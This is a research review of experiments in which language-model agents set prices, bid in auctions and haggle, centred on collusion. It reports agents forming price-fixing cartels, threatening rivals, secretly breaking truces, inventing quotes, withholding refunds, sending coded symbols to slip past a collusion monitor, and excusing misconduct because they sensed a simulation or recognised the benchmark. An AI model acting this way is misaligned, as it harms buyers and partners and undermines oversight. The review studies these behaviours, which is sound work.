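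GPT lost money for a different reason. It charged about as much as its partners on average, but its price was often above theirs just after they had cut and below theirs just after they had raised. It also kept the other sellers changing their prices. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

### Where the two studies agree

Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the goals and data of one model, whereas Lee varied the model and kept the goals and data the same. So Lee's results don't contradict the finding that a short horizon or missing price data lowers prices. Their experiments overlap most closely in the pair of 32B and 14B models, where both found that two different models can keep prices high together. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) offers further support from markets where two firms choose quantities of two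 goods. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies colluded there about as much as pairs of the same model.

Other design choices make the numbers hard to compare. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds. Lee ran every market for 200 rounds because a pilot had shown that stopping early would miss late changes, more so for some models than others. Keppo and colleagues also showed their agents up to five times as much history and stated a discount factor in the prompt, while Lee only asked for long-run profit.

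On this evidence, a mix of sellers protects buyers when at least one seller undercuts the others or responds only to current profit, but simply having two vendors in the market is not enough.

### When both sellers ask the same model

Sellers that use the same model may also coordinate without reacting to each other. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) develop a theory in which two sellers ask one model whether to charge a high or low price, and both follow its advice. In one of their examples, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller therefore earns 0.5 more by choosing the low price, whatever the rival does.

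The shared model has a hidden leaning, which is high with probability $\theta$ and low otherwise. Given that leaning, each seller independently receives advice that matches it with probability $\rho$. (This $\rho$ measures the consistency of the advice and is unrelated to detection.) After a batch of rounds, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. If sellers who received high-price advice earned more on average than those who received low-price advice, $\theta$ goes up.

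Suppose $\theta$ is one half and $\rho$ is 0.85. When one seller is advised to charge the high price, there is a 74.5 per cent chance that the other is too, because both answers come from the same leaning. A seller advised to charge the high price therefore earns about 2.62 on average, while one advised to charge the low price earns 2.38, so retraining strengthens the leaning towards high prices. If $\rho$ is 0.7, the sellers receive different advice more often. The high-price advice then yields 2.37 and the low-price advice 2.63, so retraining pushes prices down.

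Let $r$ be half of what each seller earns when both charge the high price, so that $r$ is 1.5 in this example. High prices can last only if

$$\rho > \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2},$$

which is about 0.79. Above that threshold, the outcome depends on where the model starts. With $\rho$ at 0.85 and large batches of data, $\theta$ settles at 0.846 if it begins above 0.154, and falls to zero if it begins below. Smaller batches add randomness. In 20 simulated histories that all began at one half, high prices won in 15 per cent with one round of data per retraining, 70 per cent with four rounds, and all of them with 64.

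Firms usually want consistent advice, so they reduce the randomness in the model's output. Cao and Hu point out that this common setting raises $\rho$, which makes high prices easier to sustain.

The theory's weak point is that each seller could earn more by ignoring the advice. Retraining compares sellers who received different advice, and high-price advice looks profitable only because the rival probably received it too. In the example, a seller told to charge the high price would earn 3.12 instead of 2.62 by charging the low one. Cao and Hu argue that firms seldom override automated pricing, and they treat disobedience as a lower $\rho$. The theory also leaves out market history, which the agents in the experiments use heavily. It requires the provider to learn from both sellers' prices and profits, and none of the experiments here tested this feedback loop by retraining a model on such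 data.

The shared leaning is easier to see in opening prices. Across 220 sellers in Lee's experiment, with no exchange between them, every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50. Using the same model can therefore align sellers before they observe anything about each other, but it doesn't ensure that they align on a profitable price.

In a later version of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), Cao and Hu conclude that using different AI providers pushes a market towards competition. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, by Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), finds in a theoretical model that consumers do worse when firms' algorithms are more closely correlated. But different providers' models can have similar tendencies, since they are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's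 output. Gemini and Claude come from different companies, and together they produced the highest collusion index of Lee's 11 markets.

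## What changes when the agents can send messages?

Sellers that can only observe each other's prices have to guess which price their rivals will accept, and they can guess wrong. Some of Lee's Gemini sellers got stuck at a price above the one that would maximize their combined profit, and they had no way to suggest a lower one. With messages, one seller can propose a price and the others can agree to it. But the agreement isn't binding, and a seller can use the prices its rivals have promised to charge to work out how far to undercut them.

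### Price floors by round 3

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a price-competition game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel for messages, they began colluding almost at once. In round 1, one agent pointed out that wholesale was 10 for everyone, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. Dividing a market this way is a form of collusion, because a seller with a niche to itself can charge more there. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors, below which none of them would sell.

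Sellers that couldn't send messages took much longer to settle. Lee's Claude sellers, for example, lowered their prices for about 30 rounds before stopping. Messages probably matter most in larger groups, where Keppo and colleagues' agents seemed to struggle to agree on a price without them, although Anthropic doesn't break its results down by group size.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public price board, and Anthropic calls this collusion too. The evidence is weaker here because Anthropic doesn't report what the prices were, and competing sellers with equal costs and identical goods also charge equal prices. If the agents matched at 15, they were keeping prices high, but if they matched at 10.01, the match was the result of a price war. When the agents had a private channel, their intent was not in doubt because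 they wrote it down. In a real market, those messages could also give prosecutors the proof of agreement they need.

*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* reports an experiment in which two agents acting as sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. When the agents could communicate, they showed new behaviours, including imitated concern about collusion. A firm therefore can't treat a remark about antitrust law in its agent's messages as a sign that the agent is competing.

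Measuring how much messages add to prices requires varying only the messages. Such experiments in simulated double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers, found that sellers colluded more when they could talk. *Bertrand_AI* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026) is a dataset on ordinary price competition in markets of three sellers, with six conditions that differ in how often the sellers can communicate. Half of the 240 groups contain one agent each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the other half contain three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each group played 30 rounds. The design repeats an earlier experiment with human sellers, so the data could show whether language models need less talk than people to form a cartel. But the dataset has no paper, and its description gives no results. The description also gives the dates of the experiment as March and April 2025, before one of the models,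 Claude Sonnet 4.6, existed.

### Why similar agents succeed or fail together

Being able to send messages did not help the agents in another of Anthropic's experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Anthropic attributes this to how little its agents vary. Copies of one model with similar instructions and histories tend to do the same thing, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

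In the two-price version of the standard market, where each seller charges either 1.92 or 1.47, this similarity can hold a cartel together or break it up. If two sellers always make the same choice, neither can undercut the other. If their reasoning leads them to the high price, they both stay there without either having to threaten the other. If it leads them to cut in round 40, each expects to gain 3.1 by surprising its rival but loses 11.4 because the rival has made the same plan.

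A known final round could produce this pattern. An agent might plan to cooperate until shortly before the end and then defect, and identical agents would do so in the same round. Anthropic doesn't say when or why its agents defected, so this is only one possible explanation.

An agent might also take into account its similarity to its rival. If two sellers have more than about a 69 per cent chance of making the same choice, those who choose the high price earn more on average than those who choose the low one. But one seller's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each would still earn more by cutting its price, whatever its rival did. Cao and Hu's theory of shared advice has the same weakness.

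Similar behaviour can also leave everyone worse off. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Unlike in a price war, no customer gained. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on rules might prevent such failures, depending on the model and its instructions. The same forum would let sellers fix prices, so whether a channel is desirable depends on whether outsiders gain or lose when the agents fail to coordinate.

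### Rival vending machines

The longest record of agents making and breaking agreements comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when they run businesses. *Vending-Bench 2* describes a solo test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email and sets prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other and trade stock.

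According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), undercutting is very effective in the Arena because customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Sellers therefore have a lot to gain both from agreeing on prices and from individually breaking the agreement.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel without any suggestion from the researchers. According to Claude World, a site that summarised Andon Labs' results, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs found that two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also formed cartels.

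Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, fixed prices less often, but did so knowingly. In one case it considered whether a rival might use the agents' tool for reporting unfair behaviour to report it for collusion. It concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted the proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent.

Opus 4.8 also used messages to enforce agreements, frequently threatening a price war against sellers that went below the agreed price. In one email it told a rival that it and another seller had larger reserves, and that the rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". Fish and colleagues had to look for signs of such threats in private notes and small price movements. With email, an agent can state the threat and how to avoid it, so a rival can learn of the punishment without suffering it. The threat still has to be believable,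 because a price war would cost Opus 4.8 money too.

### Who proposes and who accepts

In June, Andon Labs ran five Arena games with Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 proposed every cartel that formed. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered offering a rival an agreement because both were "getting squeezed by penny wars", and noted that the deal could pass as market stabilisation.

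Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because Fable 5 also devoted more than twice as large a share of its emails to coordination. Andon Labs then ran 24 more games in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

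Fable 5 proposed cartels but finished behind both of its rivals, including GPT-5.5, which had stayed out of them. A seller outside a cartel can profit from the cartel's high prices by charging slightly less, much as the DeepSeek sellers did when Gemini kept prices up in Lee's markets. Andon Labs doesn't show whether this is why GPT-5.5 did better.

GPT-5.5 joined price cartels in some games and refused them in others. When Andon Labs first tested it, in a round that included Opus 4.7, it reported that GPT-5.5 had won more money without misconduct, but also that it had taken part in price cartels. The praise concerned its dealings with suppliers and customers. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded every customer, whereas Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. The June finding that GPT-5.5 never accepted a cartel covers five later games against different rivals.

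### A floor of $2.15 and a price of $2.14

The best-known Arena contest took place in July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The simulation placed their machines near one another on a busy street in San Francisco. Each agent wrote under a human name and knew that its rivals were models, but not which model used which name.

All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, recounting TechCrunch's report).

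A calculation shows why one cent was enough. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and machines tied for the lowest price split the sales equally.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, rivals $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |

The cut earns Sol an extra $38.10 on the first day. Its rivals lose $39.00 between them, and customers save the remaining 90 cents. If the rivals match the cut the next day, Sol earns only 30 cents a day less than it would have under the agreement. At that rate, the losses would take 127 days to cancel the first day's gain.

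Matching a price cut can deter large cuts, as GPT-5.2's replies might have done in Tran and Yu's experiment, but it can't deter a one-cent cut when the goods are nearly identical. A harsher response would deter it. If all three sellers charged $1.50 for two days and then returned to the agreement, Sol would lose $39.00, slightly more than it had gained, but each rival would lose $39.00 too.

The rivals responded less harshly. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the contest, reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to the simulated management, because undercutting was competition, not fraud. It then matched the price of $2.14. Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be penalized or disqualified, although Opus 5 had only followed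 Sol in breaking the agreement. Management answered every report by saying that it might or might not act, but it never acted.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces in its six games, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, so Sol's betrayal was not typical of the contest. These counts don't show how many truces each model joined, so we can't tell which model was most likely to keep one. Opus 5 also identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products anyway.

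A broken agreement does the most damage to a seller that doesn't know about it. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals kept undercutting it. Opus 5 also began selling stock to its competitors and offered them bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Such a discount can enforce an agreement better than a promise can, because a rival that cuts its retail price loses the discount. Fable 5 had considered a similar tactic in June, making a competitor dependent on it for stock.

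It is not clear whether breaking truces was profitable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's final balance as $11,182, but Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that this was its average balance when it ran a machine alone.

### A round without cartels

Andon Labs reported another Arena round in September 2026, in which Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

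If cartels had been equally likely in all ten games, a split that clean would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance. The rivals changed along with the Claude model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. But the thirty rejections suggest that Opus 5.5 itself was less willing to join a cartel, and didn't merely lack partners.

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three ended with 12 to 27 per cent less than they had averaged alone. Price competition may explain the drop, but each machine may also have had fewer customers because they shared a location.

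Prices may not have been competitive even where no cartel formed. Andon Labs identified collusion from what the agents wrote and did, without comparing their prices with a competitive benchmark. Anthropic's agents matched prices through a public board without sending any messages, so sellers that refuse to agree on prices could still end up charging high ones.

### How much the Arena can show

Each Arena round consists of a few games, and the models change between rounds, so the results are better evidence of what agents will do with a messaging channel than of how often they will do it. The results also can't show how much the messages raised or lowered prices, because no model has played without email as a comparison.

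The instructions also tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year, and the management in the July contest never punished anyone. A firm that gave its pricing agent the same goal and didn't check its emails might get similar conduct, but a firm with a stricter prompt might not. The instructions can't fully explain this conduct, because models given the same task behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 refused the proposals that Opus 4.8 accepted in the same games.

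The hardest problem is that the models often know they are in a simulation. Andon Labs found that this let Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 excuse conduct they might otherwise have avoided. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. If so, the Arena exaggerates how much the models would collude in a real market. But one of Andon Labs' founders disagrees that this awareness makes the conduct harmless, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. The founder argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but it is less clear that models can do so reliably enough to restrain them.

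A model that is aware the market is simulated can also behave better than it would in a real one. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules", and at other times it considered what punishments the designers might have programmed. Opus 5.5's refusals could reflect better values, a suspicion that the designers were watching for cartels, or both.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a more recent solo test in which this suspicion affected Claude Fable 5.2's business decisions. The model recognised Vending-Bench and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed, and it treated customer complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it finished 12th. An agent that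 has read about the demand formula and suspects that its trading partners are fake is not solving the same problem as a real shop.

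## Do agents in auctions bid each other up or hold bids down?

The agents in the pricing markets were sellers, so competition between them pushed prices down. When agents compete to buy one item, they push the price up, which moves money from the bidders to the auctioneer. If the bidders hold their bids down instead, they keep that money. In most experiments with language models, bids have stayed at or below the item's value to the bidder, but many of the low bids look like habit rather than collusion.

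### What a spiral and a cartel look like

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose an item is worth $1 to each of two bidders, and the auctioneer settles ties at random. If both bid 50 cents, each wins half the time and earns 25 cents on average. If one bids 51 cents instead, it wins every time and earns 49 cents. The other can bid 52 in the next auction, and bids keep rising until both offer about $1 and earn almost nothing. This resembles a price war between sellers of identical goods, except that bids rise instead of prices falling. To collude, both bidders must keep their bids low, although each could gain by adding a cent.

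In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best bid is the item's full value to it, whatever the others do. Bidding higher only adds the risk of winning at a loss. Collusion is more stable under this rule. If A bids $1 and B bids nothing, A gets the item for free, and B can't gain by breaking the deal because it would have to pay A's $1 bid to win. B only needs a reason to accept losing, such as getting to win the next auction.

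In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Sellers who collude keep their asks high, so buyers pay more. If the sellers hold out for too long, trades don't happen and both sides lose.

### GPT-4 in a repeated first-price auction

In March 2024, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. The item was worth the same to both agents. They had the same kind of history and notes as in the pricing experiment, and after each auction they learned whether they had won and what bid would have been enough to win.

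Both versions of the prompt set long-run profit as the goal and encouraged exploration. One added that lower bids reduce payments and so raise profits when the agent wins, and the other added that higher bids make winning more likely. Each version had 12 runs.

| Reminder in the prompt | Profit per bidder, as a share of the item's value | Implied average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bids cost less | 0.115 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
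| Higher bids win more often | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The last two columns are calculated from the profits. Two bidders who each earn 0.115 leave the auctioneer with 0.77, so the reminder about low payments cost the auctioneer nearly a quarter of the item's value in each auction. The collusion index compares each bidder's profit with the competitive profit, which is zero, and the most that each could earn, which is 0.5. With the other reminder, the agents bid up to the item's value but, on average, not past it.

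The effect of the prompt is less surprising here than in the pricing experiment, because each reminder favours one side of the trade-off between winning and paying less. Fish and colleagues don't report whether agents responded to a rival's higher bid by bidding higher themselves, so the low bids may not depend on a threat of retaliation. Their 2026 follow-up with GPT-5.2 repeated only the pricing experiment.

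### One script for three rules

An agent might also bid low because it always does. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) examined more than 20,000 short plans that four models wrote before bidding. Each auction had three agents, and each agent had its own value for the item, drawn at random between $0 and $49. For GPT-4o, the researchers could compare three payment rules, including a third-price rule, under which the winner pays the third-highest bid.

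With $n$ bidders whose values $v$ are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the equilibrium bids are

$$b_{\text{first}}=\frac{n-1}{n}\,v,\qquad b_{\text{second}}=v,\qquad b_{\text{third}}=\frac{n-1}{n-2}\,v.$$

Three bidders should each bid two thirds of their value under the first-price rule, their full value under the second-price rule, and twice their value under the third-price rule, where the winner usually pays far less than it bid. GPT-4o bid almost the same way under all three rules.

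| Payment rule | Equilibrium bid ÷ value | GPT-4o's bid ÷ value | Plans to bid below value | Auctioneer's revenue at GPT-4o's bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.67 | 0.82 | 66% | about $30 |
| Second-price | 1.00 | 0.88 | 68% | about $22 |
| Third-price | 2.00 | 0.88 | 60% | about $11 |

The revenue column assumes that every agent bids exactly the share shown. In equilibrium, the auctioneer would collect about $24.50 on average under any of the three rules. GPT-4o's bidding therefore raises the auctioneer's revenue in a first-price auction and cuts it by more than half in a third-price one. The agents had no way to communicate and no later auction in which to reward or punish each other, so a cartel is an unlikely explanation for the low third-price revenue, even though an auctioneer might suspect one.

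The bids are not best responses to the other agents' bids either. If both rivals bid 82 per cent of their values under the first-price rule, an agent's most profitable bid is still two thirds of its own value.

The most common plan in the second-price auctions was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. When a plan named an amount, the agent's actual bid almost always matched it closely. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B kept the same bidding habits under different payment rules, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's results were mixed.

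In second-price auctions, prompting the agents to consider what others would bid raised their average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Explaining what happens after a winning and a losing bid reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.29.

A habit of leaving a margin could explain some of the low bids in Fish and colleagues' auctions, but not all of the results, because the same model bid nearly the full value when the prompt stressed winning.

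Newer reasoning models seem to bid closer to equilibrium than older models. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, measured how far bids lay from equilibrium, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. GPT-4o's bids were off by 28 per cent in first-price auctions and 9 per cent in second-price auctions. The bids of GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, were off by 0.1 and 0.2 per cent.

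GPT-5-mini did much worse when the item had one true value that nobody knew and each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of it. In such auctions the most optimistic bidder tends to win and pay too much, which is called the winner's curse. Bidders can lose money this way even when no one is trying to outlast anyone else. Under the first-price rule, GPT-5-mini's bids were off from the equilibrium by 30 per cent and GPT-4o's by 60 per cent.

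### Does a rising price draw agents in?

Agents bid only once in a sealed auction, so it can't show whether a rising price leads them to overbid. Zhu and colleagues also used an ascending clock auction, where the price rises in steps and each agent decides at every step whether to stay in. The last agent left wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last agent dropped out. On average, all four models stopped slightly below their value. GPT-4o's average shortfall was 50 cents, compared with $3.28 in the sealed auction, and Gemma's was 30 cents, compared with $5.27.

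However, instructions can make agents overbid. When the prompt described the bidder as risk-seeking, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid an average of $8.40 above its value in sealed second-price auctions, where taking more risk brings no advantage.

Agents didn't bid each other up when auctions were repeated either. Shah and colleagues ran a series of sealed auctions in which the agents saw earlier results, and found no meaningful learning. In a separate market modelled on eBay, agents placed 63 per cent of the decisive bids in the last period when the auction had a fixed closing time, but only 7 per cent when late bids extended the auction. When the closing time is fixed, a last-moment bid gives rivals no time to reply, so waiting can prevent a bidding war.

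### Double auctions with messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) put five sellers and five buyers, all language model agents, in a market for an unnamed metal. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Every agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, so at most 150 trades were possible. In the basic set-up, all the agents ran on GPT-4.1 and the sellers could message one another once per round. The prompt didn't suggest what to write in these messages.

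The researchers changed one part of this set-up in each of three experiments: whether sellers could send messages, which models they used, and what pressure they were under.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| With messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Without messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| All GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |
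| All Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |
| With oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| With urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| With oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is a rough estimate, found by dividing total profit by the average margin over cost. (The model experiment also used a mixture of buyers, so its GPT-4.1 row differs from the first one.)

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher and more similar prices, but the average trade price rose by less than $3 and their profits fell. The confidence intervals overlap for both price and profit. If the fall in profits is real, the explanation is that sellers lost trades by holding out for prices few buyers would accept. Each trade creates $20 of gains for the buyer and seller to share, so a drop from 79 trades to 43 would shrink the total from about $1,590 to $860, hurting both sides.

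Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. That choice is somewhat arbitrary, since with five buyers, five sellers and one lot each, any price from $80 to $100 lets everyone trade. An average just above $90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion. The agents' private reasoning is better evidence. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, found more intent to coordinate in that reasoning when messages were available.

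Claude sellers lowered their asks more readily to get a trade, while GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more. The mixed group earned the highest average profit, but the differences between the three groups were well within the margin of error.

In the oversight condition, the prompt included a warning that sellers would lose their trading licence if they colluded, and another model read their messages each round. If it found clear collusion, the program limited all later messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols such as "~" or "↓", apparently to suggest holding or lowering the price. Even so, sellers coordinated less and prices fell.

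To create urgency, a note from the chief executive told agents that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission any agent without healthy margins. Prices jumped to about $96, and adding the overseer made almost no difference. The overseer could punish sellers for what they wrote, but an agent that risks being decommissioned over its average price has a reason to refuse cheap trades whether or not other sellers do. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the high prices without collusion.

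### Newer models and the one-cent step

Nobody seems to have repeated these message and oversight tests with newer models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models in double auctions without messages, using a design from Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments with human traders. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. At the competitive price of $2.00, six pairs would trade in each of five rounds.

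| Traders | Trades per round | Average price, first and last round | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | $2.00, $1.82 | 36 to 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | $1.94, $2.24 | 58 to 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | $2.33, $2.13 | 79 to 91% |
| People (1962) | 5 to 7 | $1.80, $2.03 | – |

None of the models settled on the competitive price as closely as people had, mainly because agents usually improved on the best offer by only one cent and GPT-5.4 rarely traded until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Closing a one-dollar gap a cent at a time takes 100 turns, and a round had at most 300, enough for about three such trades. In GPT-5.4's worst round, agents protecting their own margins achieved only 36 per cent of the possible gains, which left both buyers and sellers worse off.

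The smallest model did best, although Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of size.

Their results also make two of the usual signs of collusion less reliable. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that sellers who cut their asks by one cent in a quiet market may be signalling a wish to cooperate. Struski and colleagues saw one-cent steps from both buyers and sellers in markets where no one could send messages. Prices also stayed above $2.00 in some of these markets, so a high price may only mean that the agents are slow to find the competitive price. Neither problem undermines a comparison between markets with and without messages, because the agents should have the same habits in both.

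### A model as judge

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, another open test, had 13 models trade in games with three buyers, three sellers, eight rounds and an optional chat channel. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

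Some sellers tried to fix prices. Grok 4 proposed minimum asks and a rota for who would win each round. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller told its partners that they had pushed the price from 66 to 83 and should hold their asks at 85.

The percentages are much weaker evidence than the messages. The score depends heavily on what agents write, so a model that writes a lot can look worse than one that writes little and charges the same prices. A high score also doesn't show that an agreement held or that buyers paid more because of it. The judge, o3, was also one of the 13 traders, so it judged its own games along with the rest.

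Some of the high scores are also questionable. In one game where sellers couldn't message each other, a DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14. The trade would then clear at the midpoint, 32, and the seller would beat its rivals. o3 called this textbook collusion and gave it 10 out of 10. Arranging sealed bids in secret could break the rules of a real auction, but a seller that offers a buyer a better price than its rivals do is also competing with them.

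The prompt may also have encouraged misconduct, because it described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and said that a different system handled risk checks.

### When the loser also pays

None of these auctions makes the losing bidder pay, which is the rule that drives escalation in the dollar auction. Agents that stop near their value on an ascending clock can drop out without paying, so they may not show the same restraint when losers must pay. Experiments with language models in dollar auctions, other all-pay auctions or wars of attrition are hard to find, and there may be none yet.

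In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (2026), Ferraz and Houf had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of an all-pay auction for a prize of 100 points. Two players raised a shared price in steps of 5, and both paid their last bid, as in the dollar auction.

Participants faced either another person or one of two neural networks that the researchers had trained on human play. Neither network was a language model. One imitated people, and the other favoured moves that had turned out well. The researchers varied the instructions separately from the actual opponent, but the instructions were always true. Some participants read that they faced, or might face, a human, some read about one of the two kinds of AI, and some read only that they had "an opponent".

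The median pair's average closing price was 50 points. If the loser stops one step behind, the two players together pay 95 points for a prize of 100, leaving a combined gain of only 5 points. About 14 per cent of pairs had an average closing price above the value of the prize.

Mentioning a possible human opponent raised the median price by 6.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 12.3), even though the actual opponent stayed the same. Mentioning an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 15.8). Both estimates are imprecise. Calling the opponent just "an AI", or an AI trained to imitate humans, had no detectable effect.

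The labels changed how often people raised again while already ahead, but not how often they answered a rival's bid. Raises made while already ahead accounted for more than half of what a typical participant added to the price. They don't fit the usual account of the dollar auction, in which players raise only to avoid losing what they have already bid.

Some human pairs escaped the trap by taking turns to win at low prices. Both players finished with a profit in 14.9 per cent of human pairs, compared with 5.1 per cent of pairs that included a machine, even though median prices against the machines were about 9 points lower. Ferraz and Houf attribute the difference in profit rates to the networks' training data, in which only 28 of the 206 human pairs had managed it.

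## What happens when agents haggle over many turns?

In haggling, a buyer and a seller take turns naming prices until one accepts the other's offer or gives up. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it can accept. If the seller would take as little as 50 and the buyer would pay up to 80, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Within that range, a lower price only moves money from the seller to the buyer, but if they fail to agree, both miss out on the gain.

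A concession is a move towards the other side's last offer. Suppose the seller opens at 100 and the buyer at 40. In each round the seller gives up 30 per cent of the remaining gap and the buyer 10 per cent.

| Round | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 100.00 | 40.00 | 60.00 |
| 1 | 82.00 | 46.00 | 36.00 |
| 2 | 71.20 | 49.60 | 21.60 |
| 3 | 64.72 | 51.76 | 12.96 |
| 5 | 58.50 | 53.83 | 4.67 |
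| Limit | 55.00 | 55.00 | 0 |

If a seller opens at 100, a buyer opens at 40, and the seller concedes three times as fast, the seller gives up 45 and the buyer 15, so they meet at 55. At equal speeds they would have met at 70. If the lowest price the seller would accept is 50, it gains 5 from the deal instead of 20. A firm that uses the same model and prompt for every sale is likely to repeat the mistake, and over 1,000 such sales it would earn 15,000 less.

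If the seller opens at $S_0$ and the buyer at $B_0$, and they give up shares $s$ and $b$ of the gap in each round, they meet at

$$p=\frac{b\,S_0+s\,B_0}{s+b}.$$

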